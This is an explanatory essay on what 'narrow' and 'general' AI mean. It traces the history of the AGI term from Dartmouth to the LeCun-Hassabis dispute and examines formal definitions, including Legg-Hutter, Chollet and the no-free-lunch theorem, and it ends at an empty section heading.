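# General and narrow AI, and the progression from narrow to autonomous use

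## What do "narrow" and "general" mean in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers call a system narrow if its makers built it for one task or a clearly limited set of tasks. The usual example is a chess engine. A general system can take on a wide range of tasks, including some its makers did not have in mind. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are much more general than a chess engine. The same program can translate a letter, explain a tax form and write some computer code. It can also play chess, though far less well than the engine.

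Narrow and general AI differ largely because of how people build them. A classic chess engine lists the legal moves in a position, the opponent's replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at that depth with a formula based on factors such as material and king safety, then picks the move that leads to the best score, assuming the opponent also plays well. Every part of this procedure refers to a board and pieces, so it has no use outside chess.

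Developers of a language model start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, and a huge collection of text. They hide a word, have the network give a probability to each candidate, and adjust the numbers so that the right word gets a higher probability next time. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, a chapter in the 2021 report of Stanford University's long-running study of AI, gives the example "I really enjoyed reading your...", where "book" is a more likely ending than "coffee". Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the right answers. Predicting missing words is also a single fixed task, but people write about nearly everything, and a network gets good at the task only if it captures a fair amount of grammar, fact and reasoning from the text. Developers then train it further to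 follow instructions.

A model is a trained network that, on its own, turns an input into an output and stops. An agent is a model that developers have connected to software or other tools and set to pursue a goal over many steps. A specialised tool is a narrow system that people use for the task it was built for, such as predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, roughly the range of cognitive tasks that people can. Definitions of AGI differ a good deal, so arguments about it often depend on which definition each speaker is using.

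Learning does not by itself make a system general. Most successful systems of the 2010s learned at least partly from examples that people had labelled for a particular purpose, and training a network on a new task often erased what it had learned on the old one. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Later versions needed far less knowledge of Go from their makers, and eventually did without human games and even the rules, but each trained program could still play only the game it had trained on. AI100 described the method for producing the player as general, but not the player itself. Developers can also give a broad language model a little extra training to turn it into a system that does one job very well. If a company instead leaves the model unchanged and uses it only to sort incoming mail, the model is still general despite its narrow use.

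### Generality, performance and autonomy

Many disputes about AI conflate three properties. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which a system reaches some stated level of performance. Performance, or depth, is how well the system does a given task, usually compared with skilled people. Autonomy is how far the system works without a person directing or approving its steps. Any one of these can be high while the other two are low.

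| System | Generality | Performance | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine that suggests moves to someone studying a game | Low | Above the best human players | Low |
| Early chatbot that answers one request at a time | High | Near that of an unskilled person on many tasks | Low |
| Robot vacuum cleaner on a timer | Low | Below that of a careful person with an ordinary vacuum cleaner | High |

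The chatbot row follows a classification that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, they classified a few language models, including ChatGPT and Gemini, as "emerging AGI", meaning systems equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human at a wide range of non-physical tasks. In September 2021, the AI100 panel had described every leading application of AI as narrow. Models have improved greatly since both judgements, but the DeepMind category is still useful for describing systems that can do many kinds of tasks without much skill.

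Definitions of AGI tend to combine several properties. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists this definition alongside several competing ones. OpenAI's wording requires autonomy ("highly autonomous"), performance ("outperform humans") and generality ("most economically valuable work"). A system that could outdo people at most such work but needed a person's approval at every step would therefore not be AGI under the charter, but it would count as AGI, and at a high level, on the DeepMind scale, which grades autonomy separately. People using different definitions could agree on every fact about that system and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

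Generality is also a matter of degree. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term "AGI", concedes in a 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, that "general" is a problematic word, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. But he holds that some systems are more general than others, and he had already proposed a formal measure that separates the generality of an intelligence from its degree. The psychologist Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, goes further and told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in nature. She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that these can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly, for example, but the same changeability makes them poor long-term planners. This is a good argument against a single all-purpose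 faculty, but it still allows that one system can handle more kinds of problem than another, which is all that a comparison between narrow and general systems requires.

Drawing a line between narrow and general AI is harder, partly because tasks are difficult to count. A program that translates among 100 languages does one task, or 9,900 if each ordered pair of languages counts separately. According to Scientific American, the DeepMind classification does not specify which tasks a test should contain or how many a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow.

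### Weak and strong AI

Older writing often uses "weak AI" for narrow systems and "strong AI" for general ones. Both phrases come from the philosopher John Searle, who meant something else by them. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) uses them for two views about how computers relate to minds. The weak view is that a computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for instance because it lets psychologists state and test their hypotheses more exactly. The strong view is that a computer with the right program really is a mind, that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. Searle objected only to the strong view.

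Searle attacked it with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. Following rules written in English, he hands back Chinese symbols in response to others, identifying them only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the symbols he hands back as answers. In time he follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

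One common reply is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. A defender can respond that the memorised rules form a subsystem inside the man that understands Chinese although he does not. Searle thinks this begs the question, because the only reason to believe in such a subsystem is that the answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

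We can tell a narrow system from a general one without settling this argument. Searle assumes from the start that the room gives perfect answers, so his conclusion sets no limit on what a machine can do. His example also shows that the two distinctions are independent. He chose a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who got a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying had eaten it. The program was narrow by any reasonable standard, but enthusiasts still made the strong claim that it literally understood the stories. It is just as easy to imagine a machine that does every job a person can and has no mind in Searle's sense.

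Goertzel recalls that the futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI, and "narrow AI" for its opposite. Goertzel objected that "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, but his paraphrase of that meaning is slightly off. He describes it as the hypothesis that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as if it had one. Under Searle's definition, strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program would be a mind, not only that its behaviour would entitle an observer to assume it had one.

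### From Dartmouth to Deep Blue

The founders of the field wanted to reproduce the whole of intelligence, so they had no need for the word "general". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for a two-month study by ten people at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and they expected a well-chosen group to make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and have too little memory, but that the bigger obstacle was that nobody could write programs that took full advantage of them.

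The proposal also divided intelligence into topics that researchers could study one at a time, including language, networks of artificial neurons, self-improvement, abstraction and creativity. McCarthy and colleagues did not discuss how the separate results would combine into one intelligent machine.

In 1957, Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw created the General Problem Solver (GPS). According to Wikipedia's *General Problem Solver*, they intended it as a "universal problem solver machine". In a memorandum for the research institute RAND, Newell described its purpose more modestly, as exploring both the general mechanisms of problem-solving and the way people solve problems.

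GPS used a method called means–ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks out a difference between them and looks for an operation that reduces it. If something blocks that operation, removing the obstacle becomes a new, smaller goal, and the program repeats the process for that goal. GPS could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example. Three discs of different sizes are stacked on the left-hand of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to get them all to the right-hand peg, moving one disc at a time and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc is in the wrong place, so the relevant operation is to move it. The two smaller discs are on top of it, so the new goal is to move them to the middle peg. The small disc blocks the medium one but is itself free to move, and moving it is the first of the seven moves that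 complete the puzzle.

This procedure is not specific to discs. Given another set of situations, operations and differences, the program could look for a proof in logic instead, and in this sense it was general. But a person had to supply all of that in a formal notation, and for most real problems writing the formal description is a large part of the work. A doctor deciding how to treat a patient has no complete list of possible situations and permitted operations. The size of the search was also a problem. With ten possible operations at each step, there are 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty steps, and means–ends analysis reduces that number only where the differences point reliably to useful operations. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell concentrated after this early work on the inflexibilities that kept GPS and its related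 programs from becoming a wholly general theory of the mind, and he spent his last decade on a new system, Soar, with the same aim.

Public forecasts went well beyond what the programs could do. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who had helped to write the Dartmouth proposal, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". This prediction of broad ability failed. By then funding agencies were losing patience and wanted useful applications.

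Many researchers turned to expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge of one field as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". MYCIN, which a group at Stanford wrote in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Unlike GPS, which had a general method and hardly any knowledge of the world, an expert system used a simple method to apply a great deal of knowledge about one subject. Expert systems found buyers, and in the 1980s companies and governments invested large sums in them. But the systems could fail when a problem required knowledge outside their subject. John McCarthy pointed out that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera, who would die long before finishing the course. MYCIN's rules did not include the fact that cholera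 patients urgently need fluids.

Confidence in the field collapsed again at the end of the 1980s. Through the 1990s, many researchers avoided talking about human-level AI and worked on separate problems, such as speech recognition, where they could show results. The most famous product of those years was Deep Blue, an IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips that its engineers had designed for chess, and it could not have played draughts. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists chess programs, along with systems for medical diagnosis and driving, as progress limited to specific domains.

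### The AI effect

Before Deep Blue, many people regarded strong chess as a mark of intelligence. After it won, critics said it had used brute force, which they considered mere computation. This pattern, in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, is known as the AI effect. Reading printed text and recognising speech were also once central problems of AI, and are now seen as ordinary engineering. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave its researchers with the problems they have not yet solved. A popular version of the idea, known as Tesler's theorem, is that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

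Some of this is probably vanity, a wish to keep a special place for people, but some of it seems reasonable. People who took chess as a mark of intelligence were relying on an inference that works for humans. A person who plays chess at a high level can also learn, plan and reason about other matters, so presumably a machine would too. Deep Blue showed that the inference fails for machines, because it reached the top in chess and could do none of the rest. After that, it made sense to stop treating chess as evidence of breadth, but critics who went on to deny that the machine played superb chess were indeed moving the goalposts.

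This defence works less well when the test covers many tasks. If critics name a wide range of tasks in advance and a system does well on all of them, they cannot simply point to Deep Blue. They have to explain how the system passed without the breadth they were looking for. Sometimes they can. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that tests such as the bar exam cannot show whether a system is repeating its training data or learning flexibly, so a machine that scores as well as a lawyer may not be able to do what that lawyer can.

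### How the goal got a new name

As Mitchell recalls it, some researchers felt by the late 1990s that their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as games and had lost sight of the original aim of building a broadly capable machine. They wanted a term that would bring back that aim, and they settled on one that had already appeared in a paper about war.

Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, contains the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. He feared that self-replicating machinery, or any arms industry fully automated by AI, would make peace between well-matched rivals unstable. By advanced AGI he meant systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and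 can do practically any industrial or military job that would otherwise need human intelligence. Such systems need not be modelled on the brain or be conscious, as long as they could replace people in work as varied as running a mine, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. He thus separated breadth of use from Searle's question about minds.

Nobody in AI seems to have picked up the phrase from Gubrud. Around 2002, Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel found the title too controversial and emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love it, but he liked the echo of the "g factor", psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do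 well on others. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. Peter Voss, another researcher in the same circle, remembers the naming differently. *Origin of the Term AGI* (2019) retells his version, in which he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together, at a time when they could find only about a dozen other people working in that direction. Accounts also differ on the book's date, which Goertzel's post gives as 2005 and others give as 2007. Both versions of the naming include Legg and Goertzel, and the discrepancies don't affect what the term means.

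Goertzel then began building a field around it. He told Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, that he mainly wanted to make it easier to attract money and collaborators for his own projects, though he also hoped to encourage such work in general. A first workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 convinced him that many researchers were already pursuing AGI but hiding it to protect their reputations. Annual conferences followed from 2008. Goertzel kept them open to every technical approach because he thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tended to tie the goal to one favoured method.

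Companies adopted the goal within a few years. Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis. According to a profile of Hassabis on the Society of Petroleum Engineers' site, he began to announce his subject at a talk near San Francisco in August 2010, then hesitated before saying "AGI", as if he had just realised what he was about to say aloud. OpenAI wrote the term into its charter in 2018. METR's account of firms that intend to build AGI also cites statements from Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

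According to Mitchell, definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Minsky's machine would also need physical abilities, since it was supposed to grease a car. Some recent definitions use economic results, such as $100 billion in profits, instead of abilities.

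### Did the term belittle narrow work?

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, was working in AI research when the term came into use, and she disliked it. She told Scientific American that she saw it as "a pejorative". She thinks it arbitrarily divided researchers into two camps. Those who explicitly sought a machine that could do everything humans can were seen as doing meaningful work, while everyone else was supposedly wasting effort on limited and frivolous aims. But she points out that many of those limited aims, such as teaching a computer to play games, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

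Goertzel's account partly answers the charge of disrespect. He told Muehlhauser that he gave up the title "Real AI" because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He also rejected the terms "strong" and "weak" because calling existing systems weak needlessly insulted the people who had built them, and he remarked that Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. This is a fair reply about the choice of words, but it does less to answer Bryson's complaint about attitudes. In the same interview, Goertzel says that "real AI" had long been his private name for the subject, and that he thought it had little to do with most academic and industrial work on AI. Contempt ran in both directions, though. Goertzel remembers AGI researchers who were ashamed to admit their interest to their peers, at a time when narrow work was the academically respectable choice.

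Bryson's historical point holds up better than the reply to it. DeepMind's work on Go led to learning methods that needed less and less knowledge of Go. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, in 2017 for machine translation, a narrow task. Not every narrow success was as influential, and it is hard to find a trace of Deep Blue's chess chips in a modern language model. But nobody could have identified the useful projects by checking which researchers had declared AGI as their aim. Goertzel can accept that, since he argued for a goal and left the route open, but it counts against the view that work on single tasks was a distraction from the goal.

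## Can general intelligence be defined precisely?

Researchers adopted the term AGI without agreeing on what a machine would have to do to qualify. Several people have since written definitions, one of which is a formula. The definitions disagree mostly because their authors answered two questions differently. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sets out both questions. One coauthor is Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner who thinks that general intelligence does not exist.

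The first question is whether a system must already be able to do the relevant tasks or only be able to learn them. An AI system that cannot fill in a Portuguese tax return today, but could after an afternoon with the official guide, would meet only the second requirement for that task. The second question is which tasks count. Goldfeder and colleagues list four answers: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do.

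Four well-known definitions give different pairs of answers. The first is the sentence in OpenAI's charter about systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The second is from *The Technological Singularity* (2015) by Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, developed the third with Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The fourth is from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by the AI researcher François Chollet.

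| Definition | Do or learn? | Which tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Most economically valuable work |
| Shanahan | Learn | As broad a range as a human can |
| Legg and Hutter | Do, although the system has to learn as it goes | Every environment a computer could simulate |
| Chollet | Learn | Any stated range; for general AI, roughly the human one |

Doing a task is hard to distinguish from learning one in practice. Kriuk (2026) points out in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that definitions that require learning rarely specify what counts as learning. A language model might be said to learn a task when a user explains it in a prompt, when a developer gives the model some extra training, or only when a company retrains it from scratch.

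In the charter's definition, "most" could refer to job titles, hours worked or wages paid. The list of valuable work also changes. If machines take over a kind of work and its price collapses, it stops being a large part of the economy, and people find other things to pay for. Goldfeder and colleagues complain that an examiner would have to test a system against an ever-growing set of tasks. OpenAI now seems to put less weight on AGI. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in 2026 focus less on AGI than the charter did and more on present-day issues, including power. However, OpenAI's *Our principles* still mentions possible cooperation with other "AGI efforts".

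Whether a real system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against rival definitions using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim met definitions based on task performance but failed Chollet's and others that use psychometric tests or levels of AGI. It could not be judged under economic definitions, because nobody had supplied evidence of how much labour the systems had replaced. The individual verdicts deserve little weight now, because Aguilera Briones was the only scorer and much stronger models have appeared since. The definitions still measure different quantities, so better data on one quantity will not settle a dispute about another.

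### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not use human beings as the yardstick. They began with an informal version, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into mathematics. An environment here is a program that sends the agent observations and rewards and receives its actions in return. Noughts and crosses against a fixed opponent is an environment that gives a reward for winning. The agent does not know in advance which environment it is in, and has to work that out from what happens. Its universal intelligence, written Υ, is:

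Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses each action from everything it has seen so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could run.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
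- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Σ is the instruction to add up the weighted rewards.

The shrinking weights keep the total finite even though there are infinitely many environments. They also build in Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, so an agent that tries simple explanations first will tend to score well.

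Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 4 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, which add up to 0.4375. A generalist that collects 0.6 of the possible reward in every environment scores 0.6 × 0.4375 = 0.2625. A specialist that collects all the reward in the first environment and none in the others scores 0.25, so the generalist is slightly more intelligent by this measure.

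But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that needs a page of code in one language may need a single word in another that has a built-in command for it. Legg and Hutter's measure therefore requires a choice of reference machine, an idealised computer with its own programming language. Suppose we switch to a machine on which the first environment takes 1 bit instead of 2, while the others stay the same. The weights become 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The generalist scores 0.6 × 0.6875 = 0.4125 and the specialist scores 0.5, so the ranking flips although neither agent has changed.

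Mathematicians can often ignore the choice of language when they measure complexity, because translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for long programs. Here the choice matters a great deal, because short programs carry most of the weight and a difference of one bit doubles or halves a program's weight. Hutter and Jan Leike proved in 2015 that for any agent a computer can run, some choice of reference machine gives that agent nearly the highest possible score. The formula is precise, but it gives a definite ranking only after someone chooses a reference machine, and the mathematics doesn't determine which one to choose.

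No program can compute K for every environment, because no general method exists for proving that a given program is the shortest one. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a usable test. They draw programs at random, run the agent in the environments those programs produce, and average the results. Short programs come up more often in such a draw, which roughly reproduces the weights.

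Some critics reject the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions across many environments but objects to basing the mathematics on Occam's razor. A rough calculation suggests one reason to object. Even a very compact chess program takes up a few thousand bits on an ordinary computer. If the reference machine is similar, mastering chess against that program would add less than 2^(−1000) to an agent's score, which is negligible compared with a small improvement at guessing a repeating pattern. Nearly all the tasks people care about are complex in this way, so they can influence the total only indirectly, if the skills they need also help in simpler environments.

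Goldfeder and colleagues make a different objection, that the definition is not feasible because no finite system could perform strongly in every computable environment. This seems to misunderstand Legg and Hutter's measure, which is a scale on which an agent can score far below the maximum. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that the measure emphasises ability over adaptability. This is only partly right, because an agent that does not know its environment has to learn, and any reward it misses while learning lowers its score.

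### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet thinks measuring skill is a mistake because developers can produce it by building the necessary knowledge into a system, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or by giving the system practically unlimited practice. Such a system may perform superbly at the chosen tasks and be helpless at a slightly different one. He therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", and adjusts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much it practised (its experience), and how far the new tasks differ from the practice (their generalisation difficulty).

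In Chollet's illustration, two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on a set of tasks they did not know about in advance. The one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent. Suppose two programs each play 20 hands of an unfamiliar card game, after which the first wins 70% of its games and the second 50%. If the second then plays another 10,000 hands and reaches 80%, it has become the better player. But it has not become more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because its improvement took 500 times as much practice as the first program had.

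This definition requires a stated range of tasks, so Chollet does not claim to measure intelligence in the abstract. He argues that researchers should compare a general AI with people, and that both should start with similar basic knowledge. Otherwise, researchers can mistake a difference in prior knowledge for a difference in learning ability. He also expresses the definition in the mathematics of program length, so calculating it exactly runs into the same obstacle as calculating Legg and Hutter's.

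Adjusting for prior knowledge is especially hard with large language models, because nobody can list everything a model has learned in training. Mitchell's doubt about the bar exam applies here too, since a model that learns a "new" puzzle from two examples may have been trained on many similar ones. Under Chollet's definition, only efficient learning would count as intelligence, but a researcher still has to find out whether the model learned efficiently or relied on its training.

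Intelligence may also involve more than efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts such learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole concept reduces to it. An elderly judge may be slow to learn new software and still reason brilliantly about a contract. Chollet could reasonably reply that the judge once had to acquire that skill, and that each contract is a little different from the last. But most people would call the judge intelligent without asking how long the learning took.

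### No free lunch

No machine could meet a definition of general intelligence that required it to solve any problem at all. One mathematical reason is that some problems have no general solution. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives the example of the halting problem, which is to decide for any given program whether it will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this in every case.

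Another limit, on learning, comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which goes back to David Wolpert's work in the 1990s. The theorem concerns a learner that sees the right answers for some inputs and has to guess the rest. All learning methods do equally well on the unseen inputs if we average over every possible relationship between inputs and answers, giving each the same weight.

The smallest case has two inputs, A and B, and a yes-or-no answer for each, so there are four possible functions. The learner sees the answer for A and guesses the answer for B. Three possible strategies are to repeat A's answer, to reverse it, and to always guess yes.

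| Answer for A | Answer for B | Repeat | Reverse | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Yes | No | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Wrong | Right | Right |
| No | No | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Each strategy is right in two cases out of four. No strategy can do better, because once the learner has seen a yes for A, two functions remain possible, and they give opposite answers for B. Any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same is true after a no for A.

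The result depends on giving the four functions equal weight. Suppose A and B are two mushrooms from the same patch, and a learner is told whether A is poisonous and must predict whether B is. In reality, the two are usually the same species. If their answers match 90% of the time, and poisonous and safe mushrooms are equally common, then a learner that repeats A's answer is right 90% of the time, one that reverses it is right 10% of the time, and one that always says yes is right half the time. The first learner does far better than the others because it assumes that mushrooms from the same patch are alike, and they usually are.

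The theorem rules out a learner that beats the alternatives on all conceivable problems, but a learner could still do well across the enormous variety of problems that the world presents. Those problems have a lot in common. Objects persist, similar causes tend to have similar effects, and the same grammar appears in a contract and a recipe. A system that relies on such regularities can be good at both medicine and plumbing, but as a result it does poorly on problems where the regularities fail, most of which nobody will ever want solved. Legg and Hutter's weights also avoid the theorem's limit, by making simple environments count for more.

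Goldfeder and colleagues rephrase the theorem in terms of energy. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This is a different argument, however, and it assumes that every task needs its own share. A student who has learned to read does not have to learn to read again for chemistry. Goldfeder and colleagues also note that tasks can interfere with one another inside a network. The balance between sharing and interference therefore needs to be measured, and neither argument alone shows that specialised systems perform better in practice.

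Majumdar concludes, more carefully, that a claim of generality has no definite meaning until we specify the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. An office assistant might succeed at 80% of clerical tasks and 10% of household repairs. It would succeed 73% of the time overall if nine in ten of its tasks were clerical and 45% if the two kinds were evenly split, and neither figure is its true generality.

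Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI, but his proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If the definition requires success on 95% of tasks and a system succeeds on 98%, someone would have to replace just over 3% of the tasks with ones it always fails to bring it below 95%. An arbitrarily small change could disqualify only a system that is already at the threshold. Majumdar's own definition of AGI requires both breadth and autonomy, as OpenAI's charter does, and adds the use of tools.

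### LeCun against Hassabis

Many of these arguments surfaced in a public quarrel in December 2025. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes an earlier talk in Paris in which LeCun called the term a misnomer because human intelligence is "quite specialized". In December he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human generality is an illusion. His main example was that people are terrible at chess compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. He added that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

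Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, but argued that the brain's architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In this respect he compared brains and today's large AI models to Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted his agreement.

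Goldfeder and colleagues answer for LeCun's side in the 2026 paper. They deny mixing up the two ideas, because in their view humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are approximately equivalent to Turing machines, but say it would not matter much if they were. They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

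Much of this disagreement is about words. Both sides agree that finite systems must specialise, and that people are much worse at chess than machines. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". Goldfeder and colleagues defend this objection by arguing that a field should not misname its main goal, and they call it a contradiction when Chollet describes human intelligence as general only in a limited sense. But ordinary English allows "general" to have a limited sense. A hospital is called general because it treats a wide range of conditions, even though it cannot treat every conceivable one.

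The claim about the tiny sliver is true. A function that gives a yes or no for each combination of 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ answers, and nearly all such functions have no description shorter than the full list. No brain could store that list, and neither could all the computers in the world. The same limit applies to a chess engine, a person and any machine anyone will ever build. If we measure breadth as a share of all possible functions, they all score practically zero, so the measure cannot show that the person is broader than the chess engine. LeCun's own remarks to Manyika suggest why the missing functions need not worry us much, since he says that any measure of complexity will class almost everything as random.

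Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is also a factual claim, but it is weaker than it sounds. Any old home computer could run every program if it had unlimited memory and time, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Searle's man in the Chinese room can follow any program too. The hard part is finding the right program through learning, and there the claim fails if taken literally. Suppose a learner is itself a program that predicts the next digit, 0 or 1, in a sequence. Someone can write a second program that runs a copy of the learner, computes its next prediction, and outputs the other digit. The resulting sequence is computable, and the learner gets every digit wrong. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963, and it shows that no computable learner can learn everything computable, however much time and memory it has. Hassabis may have meant only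 that for each computable task, some state of the architecture performs it. That is much more plausible, but it doesn't explain how the system would reach that state.

LeCun's claim that some useful tasks are beyond human abilities is better supported. People cannot navigate by echolocation as bats do, and no amount of practice would let them play chess as well as a modern engine. But people built the engine, and whether that counts as evidence of human generality depends on whether we are judging an unaided brain or a person with tools and colleagues. Neither side specified which it meant.

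LeCun and Hassabis's factual disagreement about AI is over how and when machines will reach human ability. LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will eventually match humans in every domain. Fortune (2026) reports that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. Later that year, Hassabis said at Google's developer conference that he believed AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* (2026). Even if they agreed to replace "general" with "human-level", they would still disagree about whether present methods are enough.

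### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a definition must be feasible, consistent with its own wording, and possible to assess, and that the usual definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. They want to replace AGI as a goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. SAI requires learning, and they measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

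They acknowledge that the idea is close to Chollet's, but they refuse to call it general and see no reason to use human performance as the benchmark. They have a point about the benchmark, because a test made only of human tasks would give no credit to a system that could predict the behaviour of a living cell, which LeCun describes as too complex for any one person to understand.

SAI has some trouble with Goldfeder and colleagues' own tests. "Any task humans can do" is as broad as the scope of many AGI definitions, so the new term drops the word "general" but keeps most of what people use it to mean. They also leave "useful" undefined and say that their argument does not depend on its exact meaning. But an examiner who wants to time how quickly a system learns new tasks has to choose the tasks, and a system may learn chemistry quickly and carpentry slowly. SAI therefore has a milder form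 of the problem they raise against OpenAI's definition, the difficulty of choosing tasks. Measuring speed alone also favours a system that already knows most of the answer, which Chollet's adjustment for prior knowledge is supposed to correct.

### Who does the adapting?

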